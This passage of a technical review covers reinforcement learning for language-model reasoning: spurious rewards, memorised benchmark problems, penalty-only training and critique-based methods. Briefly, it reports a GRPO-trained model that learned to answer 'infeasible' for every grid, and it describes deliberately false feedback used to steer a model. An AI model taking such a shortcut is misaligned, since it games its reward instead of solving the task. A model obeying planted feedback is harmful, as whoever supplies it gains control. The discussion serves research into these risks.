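The reported starting score may also be too low, which would exaggerate all the gains. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, reports that critics put the untrained model at 64.3%. From that starting point, random rewards would have added 6.5 points and true rewards 14.2. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason for the low score. The base model was never trained on the official chat template, the fixed text placed around a question in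 a dialogue, and it does much worse with the template than without it. Part of the apparent gain therefore comes from the model adapting to the template.

Shao and colleagues also examined how training changed the answers. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions contained Python code, which the model wrote without being able to run it. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those in words alone. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect, raising its score to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

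More frequent use of code cannot fully explain the gains. When the team rewarded only responses that matched a wrong label and contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 as much as before, although its gains on harder tests shrank.

### Clipping, leaked problems or a strong starting model

A switch to code explains how the scores rose, but not why random rewards caused the switch. Shao and colleagues attribute the switch to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. With the usual limit of 20%, rewards stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, and penalties stop lowering it once it has fallen by 20%. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, above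 the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping never stops rewards from raising it, while penalties stop at 0.68. For a token at 0.05, rewards stop at 0.06 and penalties at 0.04. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

The experimental evidence on clipping conflicts. Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways and found no reliable gain over 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training and found that runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this size comparison,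 which ignores direction. Under random rewards the ordinary signal averages zero, so it largely cancels over many updates, while a small correction that always points the same way accumulates.

Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, both models completed 0.0% of the problems. Qwen had evidently memorised a large part of MATH-500, and random rewards might simply have made it recite the answers more often.

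To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps that no model could have memorised. True rewards improved Qwen steadily, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse. But true rewards had an additional advantage in this comparison. Exact answers with many decimals were too rare to reward, so the team scored each response by how close it came to the right number, while the random reward was still either 0 or 1.

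Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. During training on incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. Llama's perplexity rose on both. They traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 of Qwen and could strengthen or weaken it by rescaling particular neurons.

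Some of Yan and colleagues' evidence fits memorisation less well. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include problems it had learned to solve. They also chose MinervaMath as one of their two contaminated sets because spurious rewards changed the model's scores on it so much. Yet in Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each one. The model could have memorised the answers without the exact wording, but the completion test does not show that it did.

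Chen and colleagues propose that a strong starting model matters more than leaked problems. Suppose $n_c$ of a group's $G$ rollouts are correct. With true rewards, their GRPO scores before scaling add up to $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Random rewards reduce this total, on average, by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the rollouts are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Strong models therefore lose less, which fits their steadier training curves. But the loss always equals the total it is taken from, so correct rollouts gain nothing on average, no matter how strong the model is. The formula explains why random rewards do little damage to a strong model, but not why they improve it.

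The experiments support a role for model strength. Without clipping, random rewards raised a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. But the Llama model's gain is poor evidence against memorisation, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both its base model and its teacher.

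Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided leaked problems by testing on synthetic ones, and separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of its rollouts. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after the start of a further stage with more task-focused data. They trained both versions on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On the earlier version's rollouts, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On the later version's rollouts, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Neither leaked problems nor better rollouts can explain these differences, so the starting model must matter.

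In one test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One of 32 runs raised a later checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The instruction was apparently enough to bring out mathematical behaviour that random updates could sometimes strengthen.

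The best runs overstate what a trainer could obtain without answers. The largest jump with shared rollouts, from 13.5% to 80.0%, came from a group of runs that gained only 4.5 points on average. Picking out such a run requires testing all 16 against known answers, which adds information about correctness that the reward does not contain.

The three explanations can all be partly right. Memorisation explains much of Qwen's result on MATH-500, because the model had demonstrably memorised many of the problems and gained much less on new ones. Memorisation cannot explain the result on Mao and colleagues' synthetic problems. The model must already have been able to solve more of these than its score indicated, and clipping is at most one of the ways noise can bring out such an ability.

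### What this means for penalty-only training

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12.5 points on MATH from penalties alone, but given the coin-toss experiments, this gain does not show that the model learned from the content of the verdicts. Zhu and colleagues also tested a second model, Qwen3-4B, but its results do not remove the doubt, because Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in the Qwen3 series.

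But true rewards did better than random ones even on MATH-500, and much better on new problems, so the coin-toss experiments do not show that the verdicts were useless. Memorisation also does not easily explain why penalty-only training kept more variety than positive-only training, since both runs started from the same model with the same memorised problems.

Random penalties alone would not necessarily have worked either. Shao and colleagues' runs rewarded half of the responses, and the clipping explanation depends on those rewards. With penalties alone, the upper limit never applies, and the lower limit stops pushing each token down once its probability has fallen by the same proportion, so the process that favours likely tokens is missing. Clipped training on random rewards also reduced the entropy of the model's output in Chen and colleagues' experiments, whereas Zhu and colleagues'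 penalty-only model kept its entropy.

A direct test would penalize one copy of a model for wrong answers and another copy, the same number of times, for randomly chosen answers. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families.

### Imitating wrong solutions

Penalty-only training treats a wrong solution as text to avoid. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how much useful material such text contains by training a model to imitate it. They built two training sets from a public collection of DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, one with only right final answers and the other with only wrong ones. Both sets covered the same problems and had 19,000 solutions each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each set.

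| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuned on right solutions | 52.8% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuned on wrong solutions | 41.7% | 34.0% |

The wrong solutions produced about three quarters of the improvement. Both fine-tuned models started from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, but the first row shows the Instruct version, so the gains in the table are approximate. This does not affect the comparison between right and wrong solutions.

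The wrong solutions helped because most of their content was not wrong. DeepSeek-R1 writes long solutions in which it checks its work, finds mistakes and tries other approaches. Yang and colleagues found this behaviour more often in the wrong solutions than in the right ones, partly because the wrong ones tend to be longer. A model that imitates them learns how to work through a hard problem, even if the attempt failed. Because of their length, 19,000 wrong solutions probably also contained more text to learn from than 19,000 right ones.

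The training raised the probability of wrong solutions without telling the model they were wrong, so the model was not learning from criticism. The answer key only sorted the solutions, and the useful content came from a stronger model. The result matters for penalty-only training because penalizing a whole response suppresses the checking and correction in it along with the mistake.

A second result from the same team shows that the value of wrong solutions depends on what the model can already do. The team had a 14B Qwen model, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, generate its own. Further training on only the correct ones lowered its AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points. Every method that also used the wrong ones, mostly by making them less probable, did better. The model had already learned the style of long reasoning and gained nothing from more examples of it, but it could still benefit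 from training against its own mistakes.

### How penalties can damage a model over time

Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only model declined after hundreds of updates. Late in training, a growing share of the penalties may come from problems the model cannot solve, because it now solves the others reliably. When every attempt at a problem fails, the penalties don't distinguish better responses from worse ones and add only noise.

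This noise tends to flatten the model's predictions. Suppose the model must choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the solution fails whichever one it writes. With a step size of 1 in the loss that Zhu and colleagues used, penalizing the likely token lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.88, while penalizing the unlikely token raises the likely one to 0.98. The model writes the likely token nine times out of ten, so the average change in that token's logit is zero, but the average entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.338. But if both tokens start at a probability of 0.5, the same update lowers the entropy.

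Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for random rewards without clipping. In a choice between two tokens, small updates raise the expected entropy when the leading token has a probability above 0.824, and lower it otherwise. Models are nearly certain of most tokens they write, such as the next word in a fixed phrase, so noise mostly affects predictions that were already fine. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also rose in the experiments when it was trained on random rewards without clipping.

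Flattening can then reinforce itself under penalty-only training, because a model that writes more unlikely tokens makes more mistakes and so receives more penalties. With rewards alone, by contrast, a model that succeeds less often receives fewer updates.

Penalizing correct steps in failed solutions also does more harm as solutions get longer, since Yang and colleagues' imitation experiment suggests that long solutions contain many such steps.

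Penalties can also make responses longer. Many versions of GRPO, including the one that Wu and colleagues used, divide a response's score by its number of tokens. A penalty of 1 then amounts to 0.002 per token for a failed response of 500 tokens, but only 0.001 for one of 1,000. Suppose the model could stop after 500 tokens or continue to 1,000, each with a probability of one half, and both responses would fail. The average push on the decision to stop is

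$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{1000}-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)=-0.00025$$

The model learns to continue, although continuing does not help. Ordinary GRPO counteracts this because a short correct response gets more reward per token than a long one, but penalty-only training has no such reward.

The distilled Llama that reached 76.6% without clipping suddenly collapsed around step 150, when its updates became too large. This run used both random rewards and penalties, so penalties alone did not cause the collapse, but it shows that a rising score doesn't guarantee stable training.

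### Repairs and what they add

The simplest fixes limit the size or direction of the updates without adding any information about the right answer. Chen and colleagues regard clipping mainly as such a safeguard. With clipping on, the same distilled Llama improved by a comparable amount under random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO, which addresses the length problem by no longer dividing by the number of tokens. In the example above, stopping and continuing would then receive equal penalties, and the push toward longer responses would disappear.

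Reusing old rollouts requires a stronger limit. Yang and colleagues generated all responses once, with the original model, and then trained on them repeatedly. Their basic method adjusts the logarithm of each response's probability. When that probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a penalty never runs out of room. They therefore added a term that ties the model to its starting point. For a response $y$ with reward $r$ in a group with average reward $\bar r$, they maximise, apart from averaging,

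$$\sum_t\beta_t\,(r-\bar r)\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\frac{\tau}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\tau$ sets the strength of the tie, and $\beta_t$ is 1 in the basic method. If training could adjust each response separately, the logarithm of the ratio would equal $(r-\bar r)/\tau$ at the optimum. With $\tau=0.1$, the probability of a wrong response with a score of −0.25 would settle at about 8% of its original value instead of falling indefinitely.

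Zhu and colleagues' own repair, adding back a tenth of the reward, also trains the model on correct solutions.

Yang and colleagues' main fix protects correct steps in failed solutions by lowering $\beta_t$. A program divides each failed solution into steps, and two models judge each step. One is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, and the other is a smaller model trained to grade mathematical steps. If both mark a step correct, its tokens get a lower $\beta_t$. A value of 0.5 halves the penalty, 0 removes it, and a negative value turns it into a reward. Claude is instructed to mark steps that build on a mistake as wrong, but to mark a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new approach as right.

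This method outperformed the team's four baselines on AIME 2024 and 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test outside the scope of the training data. Using both judges worked better than using either one alone. Some of the baselines penalise whole solutions, so the gain over them suggests that protecting good steps is worthwhile. However, the model still trained on its correct solutions, and the penalties no longer came from verdicts alone. An answer key identified the failed solutions, and a stronger model decided which parts of them to spare. Claude may have been able to solve many of the problems itself, so its marks could reflect knowledge of the right answer as well as an ability to spot mistakes.

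## Turning written critiques into better first attempts

A critic that can mark single steps as right or wrong, like the two judges in Yang and colleagues' experiment, can usually also describe the mistake in writing. Language models can often correct an answer after reading such a critique, but most users want a good answer the first time, before any critique. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on critiques to improve its first answers.

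### Why practice at revising is not enough

The model makes a first attempt $y_0$ at the original problem $x_0$ and receives a critique $c_0$. It then sees a longer prompt $x_1$, which contains all three, and writes a revised answer $y_1$. The obvious way to train on such exchanges is to reward both answers and apply GRPO to the whole exchange.

Song and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the learner and Qwen3-235B, which has about thirty times as many parameters, as the critic. One of their tasks was Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Accuracy after a critique rose from 11.9% to 63.6%. First-attempt accuracy reached only 35.2%, slightly less than the 37.3% from ordinary GRPO, which uses no critiques.

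The same weights produce both answers, but the distributions $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_0)$ and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1)$ can change separately. A reward for the revision directly raises only the probability of that text given $x_1$. The model can earn the reward by getting better at following critiques, which doesn't help when it has no critique.

Practice at revising sometimes improves first attempts. In Binary Matrix, which asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, GRPO with revisions brought first attempts to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO. On the other tasks, the two methods gave similar first attempts.

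### Training the original prompt on the revised answer

Song and colleagues' first method is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to produce unaided what it produces when given extra information. The model writes its revision after reading the critique, but the update treats the revision as a reply to the original problem. For $N$ exchanges about one problem, the weights move in the direction

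$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_1^i-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1^i\mid x_0),\qquad b=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_0^j$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the rewards for the first and revised answers. The prompt after the bar is $x_0$, so the critique has disappeared. For this to make sense, the revision must read like a fresh solution, and the instructions to the learner forbid any mention of the critique or the earlier attempt.

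The baseline $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts. GRPO would normally subtract the revisions' own average from each revision's reward, but this leaves nothing to learn from when good critiques make every revision right. Suppose two of eight first attempts at 17 × 24 are right, and all eight revisions are right. The revisions' own average is 1, so subtracting it gives each revision a score of zero. Subtracting the first attempts' average of 0.25 instead gives each a score of +0.75. If each revision has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right about two thirds of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under the usual baseline. With the first-attempt baseline, the update shrinks only as the first attempts improve.

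When every first attempt fails, $b$ is zero, so right revisions score 1, wrong ones score 0, and the method only imitates the right revisions. Wrong revisions get negative scores only once some first attempts succeed. Song and colleagues also tested imitating only the right revisions throughout, and it did worse.

The formula leaves out a correction that theory would require. The model sampled the revision from $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1)$, so an unbiased estimate of how to improve first attempts would multiply each term by

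$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)}{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_1)}$$

This ratio becomes unmanageably large for long answers. On AIME 2024 problems, its logarithm averaged 142 over a whole answer, a factor of more than $10^{61}$. Training was still unstable when the team limited the ratio to a narrow range, so they dropped the ratio.

Dropping the ratio also removes the dependence on the prior that limits penalty-only training. A right answer that the model would almost never have written unaided gets full weight as soon as a critique has helped the model write it once, whereas the ratio would have given it almost no weight. The drawback is that the method becomes partly imitation of text the model wrote with help, rather than pure reinforcement learning on first attempts.

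### Learning to predict the critique

Song and colleagues' other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to write the critique itself. The model sees the problem and its own attempt, and the training adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(c_0\mid x_0,y_0)\big]$$

with a weight of 0.2 to ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers. A template around $x_0$ and $y_0$ asks for a critique. In the running example, the model would read the solution that ends in 398 and learn to write that its second line is wrong.

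The added loss doesn't train the model to write solutions, so it is not obvious why it should improve first attempts. Song and colleagues point to how rarely a weak model earns a reward. The untrained Llama solved 0.1% of the Binary Matrix problems, and a training batch contained 256 rollouts, so it would succeed about once every four batches. But every failed rollout comes with a critique of up to 200 words, and the model can learn from each word.

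They support this with a theoretical analysis of the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from a problem and an answer before it generates words. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rollouts succeeds, reliably estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rollouts. The successes may also carry information about only a few of the directions in which the representation could change. Training the model to predict critiques changes the representation in other directions too, if the critiques are varied enough. The analysis assumes a simplified model and rollouts that stay the same during training, and does not prove that accuracy improves.

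Another, simpler explanation is that a critique by a much larger model often contains correct reasoning about the problem, so a model that learns to reproduce the critique also learns to reproduce that reasoning. The same explanation may apply to Critique Fine-Tuning, which trains on critiques alone.

### Results on puzzles, mathematics and stories

The table shows accuracy in percent on the first attempt (before the arrow) and following a critique (after the arrow). In Shortest Path, the model has to find a route through a grid with obstacles. For the mathematics tests, the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,000 competition problems.

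| Task | Untrained | GRPO, single answers | GRPO with revisions | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 → 11.9 | 37.3 | 35.2 → 63.6 | 80.2 → 89.6 | 88.0 → 91.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 → 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 → 97.8 | 97.6 → 98.9 | 97.8 → 99.3 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 → 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 → 83.6 | 83.0 → 89.2 | 90.5 → 97.6 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 → 58.3 | 52.6 | 52.3 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 72.5 | 56.7 → 77.1 |
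| AIME 2024 | 2.5 → 4.2 | 5.8 | 2.5 → 14.2 | 8.8 → 18.5 | 8.3 → 25.0 |

On the puzzles, both methods closed most of the gap between first attempts and revisions. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. The two methods beat ordinary GRPO by 2.2 and 4.1 points on MATH-500, and by about one problem out of 30 on AIME. Training on DeepMath, a larger and harder collection, nearly doubled the margins on MATH-500, where GRPO scored 55.8% and the new methods scored 59.8% and 63.6%. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques speed up learning most when training and test problems are alike. This may explain the larger gains on the puzzles, since a single program generated all the puzzles of each type.

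Part of the advantage on Shortest Path comes from a failure of ordinary GRPO, which taught the model to answer "infeasible" for every grid. GRPO's 38.5% score may be little more than the share of grids that have no route. A critic that points out an open cell corrects this habit.

Success also depends on the model producing correct revisions to distil. Before training, critiques helped it greatly on MATH-500 but not at all on Binary Matrix or Shortest Path. At the start of training on those two puzzles, it produced hardly any correct revisions, so it first had to learn how to use a critique.

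On LitBench, a test of story writing marked from 1 to 10, GRPO scored 6.83, self-distillation 8.80 and feedback modelling 8.40. A method that rewrites the prompt in response to feedback, without changing the weights, scored 8.25. A language model gave the marks, so the gains partly reflect what such models score highly. On WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing, the same self-distillation and feedback modelling models beat GRPO by less than a point.

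To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a single sentence telling the model whether its previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500. Under GRPO with revisions, the replacement made little difference to first attempts at Knights and Knaves, as expected, since that method transfers little to first attempts. The critiques thus contributed something beyond a verdict, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was the location of the error or the correct answer.

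### What the critic gave away

The critic received the problem and the learner's solution but no answer key. Its instructions were to check the solution step by step, identify mistakes, give "concrete, actionable hints" and finish with a verdict. It was not told to withhold the answer, and a model of that size can solve many of these problems.

Two of the critiques that Song and colleagues publish do contain the answer. In a Shortest Path example, the learner had declared the grid infeasible, and the critic listed every cell on a valid route. The learner only had to translate the cells into "right, down, down, down". In a mathematics example, the learner had used the right approach but added two numbers wrongly, and the critic gave the correct sum, 56,841, which was the final answer.

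A Knights and Knaves example has no such leak. The critic objected that the learner had assumed without proof that one character was honest, and recommended testing assumptions for contradictions. The learner's revision identified all the liars correctly, but it never wrote out such a test. It discussed several strategies and then gave the answer. Three examples are too few to show how often leaks occurred, but they show that the ablation cannot count as evidence that locating errors helps on its own.

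Correct answers also influenced training through the reward, which both methods used throughout. A checker scored first and revised answers for the puzzles and mathematics, and a language model scored them for the stories. In self-distillation, these scores determine which revisions the model learns to produce. In feedback modelling, the model learns to produce the critiques themselves but still receives rewards for its answers. The experiments show that critiques help when added to a reward, but do not test whether critiques could replace it.

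### Three kinds of critique for problems the model keeps failing

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the critique reveals. Its method, Critique-GRPO, starts with several attempts at a problem, as GRPO does. If all of them fail, the model reads a critique of each attempt and revises it. A few revisions are then added to the group, with correct ones chosen first. Suppose eight attempts have failed and one correct revision is added. The average reward is 1/9, so the revision scores +0.89 and each failure −0.11. Ordinary GRPO would have learned nothing from the eight failures alone. As in self-distillation, the model learns the revision as a reply to the original problem. An extra weighting strengthens the words in the revision that the model would have been unlikely to produce.

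The team first tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had stopped improving under GRPO training. It failed all four attempts on 29% of the training problems. The table shows how many of these problems it could solve after each kind of critique. It then shows the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on eight tests after full training with Critique-GRPO.

| Critique | Failed problems solved after critique | Qwen2.5-7B, test average | Qwen3-8B, test average |
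|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | – | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| None (Dr. GRPO) | – | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| "Incorrect", with the true final answer | 6.9% | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step evaluation | 55.4% | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Surprisingly, telling the model the final answer helped no more than telling it that it was wrong. After training, the final answer added less than one point. This is somewhat reassuring about leaks, because a critique that reveals only the final answer may do little harm to the experiment. With step-by-step evaluations, the model solved eight times as many problems. These evaluations can locate the error, but they can also contain corrected steps, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two either.

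Dr. GRPO is the fairer baseline because, like Critique-GRPO, it omits the term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Over that baseline, Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.4 points with full critiques and 2.0 with only the verdict. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, revisions after step-by-step critiques contributed 0.6 points, choosing the better revisions 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words 3.1.

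The averages also depend heavily on two short tests. AMC23 has 40 problems and AIME 2024 has 30, yet each counts as much as the longer tests. Compared with Dr. GRPO, the model with full critiques solved nine more AMC problems and two more AIME problems. These eleven account for more than four fifths of its 4.4-point lead in the average. The model did slightly worse on MATH-500.

One result is evidence against the suspicion that a stronger critic simply passes on its own solutions. The learner averaged 47.1 with GPT-4o as the critic in the main runs, 46.8 with Llama-3.1-405B, and 48.0 with DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained specially to criticize. It therefore did at least as well with a critic of its own size. DeepCritic may also have corrected steps, but it had little extra knowledge to pass on.

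### Learning what kind of answer earns which critique

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid numerical rewards, arguing that a number discards most of what a critique contains. For example, "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8.

One method reverses feedback modelling by placing the critique before the problem and training the model to write the response that received it. The model learns from every pair of response and critique, good or bad, so nobody has to sort them. After training, the user puts a favourable critique before a new problem, and the model writes the sort of answer that would receive it.

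If training works perfectly, the resulting feedback-conditional policy is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,y)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the probability that response $y$ draws critique $c$. This is Bayes' rule. Take again the model that answers 17 × 24 with 398 in 60% of cases and with 408 in 35%. Suppose the critic writes "correct and clear" about 90% of the answers with 408, 10% of those with 398 and none of the others. The products are 0.315 and 0.06, so a model asked for a "correct and clear" answer would write 408 in 84% of cases.

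The formula also implies that an answer with zero probability in the original model has zero probability in the new one, whatever the critique. A further stage of training loosens this limit somewhat. The model answers under a favourable critique, the critic comments on the new answers, and the model trains on the new pairs. Luo and colleagues also hope that a model which has seen "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" can produce an answer that is correct and fast, since language models can combine descriptions they have only seen separately.

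In pilot experiments, the method matched or surpassed both GRPO and fine-tuning on selected good responses, and it did so without a checker. Of the designs in this section, it comes closest to learning from criticism alone. The critic must still be able to tell good answers from bad ones, so the method relies on the critic's knowledge instead of an answer key.

### Rereading a failed attempt with the feedback in hand

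In all the methods so far, somebody has to write something new, either a revised answer or a critique that serves as training text. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to grade the words of the original attempt. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), runs the same model twice over one rollout. The first pass sees only the problem. The second also sees feedback $f$, such as an error message from a program. For every possible token $v$ at position $t$, the score is

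$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Tokens that look better in the light of the feedback gain probability, and tokens that look worse lose it.

In one example, a model asked to write a function that returns all numbers up to $n$ wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." Suppose the model originally gave "+" a probability of 0.8 after `n` and a closing bracket 0.2, and the feedback changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The plus sign then scores −2.1 and the bracket +1.5, while the words before them score close to zero. Penalty-only training, by contrast, also penalizes the correct parts of a failed attempt.

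On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it needed a quarter as many rollouts to reach GRPO's final score. The advantage grew with model size, which makes sense if the method depends on how well a model understands feedback.

But much of that feedback was correct code rather than criticism. If any rollout in the group had solved the problem, the second pass included that program. It included the error message only when every attempt had failed. The model had written that program itself, but the tests had identified it as correct. In separate experiments on science questions and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues gave the model only its own successful attempts, with no written feedback. SDPO still beat GRPO overall, 70.2% to 66.6%, though GRPO remained ahead in biology.

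SDPO's experiment on very hard programming questions is a better test of criticism. The original model solved these questions less than 3% of the time, even with 64 attempts. SDPO trained the model on a single question while the model was trying to solve it, and found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed for the same chance of success. Until its first success, the model has no correct program to learn from, so any progress up to then must come from the failures and the feedback on them, or from the changed prompt.

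*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a negative result from applying SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. The model averaged 26.3% when the prompt for the second pass included detailed feedback on errors and speed, and 30.4% when it included no feedback. The three runs with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction was the same in all three. The paper suggests that smaller models or harder tasks might benefit more. A similar comparison that removed only the feedback would make the LiveCodeBench result easier to interpret.

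### When the critique is wrong

Critics make mistakes, especially on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues rated only 60% of the step-by-step critiques as valid for the problems that their model kept failing. The effect of a false critique on the model depends on the design.

Self-distillation and Critique-GRPO have considerable protection against false critiques. Song and colleagues normally end the exchange once the first attempt is right, and Zhang and colleagues ask for revisions only when every attempt has failed, so a false critique can rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a false critique leads to a wrong revision, the reward keeps the model from imitating that revision. Both safeguards need a checker that can identify right answers. They are weaker in Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques because, by Zhang and colleagues' description, the critic's verdict also sets the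 reward, so a critic that approves a wrong solution also rewards it. Checking final answers also doesn't catch a revision that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

Feedback modelling has no such filter for the critiques. The model learns to reproduce all of them, including mistaken ones such as an objection to "17 × 20 = 340", and rewards on its answers can only partly correct the effect.

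With a feedback-conditional policy, the kind of error the critic makes matters more than how many it makes. If the critic praises answers at random, $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the same for every response and the policy doesn't change. But if the critic shares the model's misconception and praises 398 in 90% of cases and 408 in 10%, the same calculation as before raises the probability of 398 from 60% to 94%.

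SDPO is the most vulnerable to wrong feedback, since its scores depend only on how the feedback changes the model's predictions. If the function should have included $n$ and somebody wrote "Don't include n" by mistake, training would lower the probability of the model's correct code unless the model discounted the feedback. Error messages from a program are fairly reliable, but comments from users are not, and Song and colleagues expect that real feedback would need filtering before training.

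Training can worsen the problem by rewarding obedience. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to take in whole critiques may learn to follow any critique, even a false one. They treat deliberately false feedback as a security problem, because whoever supplies the feedback can steer the model. They recommend recording where each piece of feedback came from, so that a trainer can decide how far to trust it.

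## Teaching a model to find errors, including its own

The most convenient critic of an answer is the model that wrote it, but a critic is useful only if it finds real mistakes. By 2023, several groups had reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated some of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that the gains vanished when nobody told the models which answers were wrong.

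### Reviews that made answers worse

In each test, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer in response to a second prompt, and then answered again after reading its review. One review prompt began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." The model went through up to two rounds and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

The table shows the percentage of right answers on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In the last column, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched an answer key.

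| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

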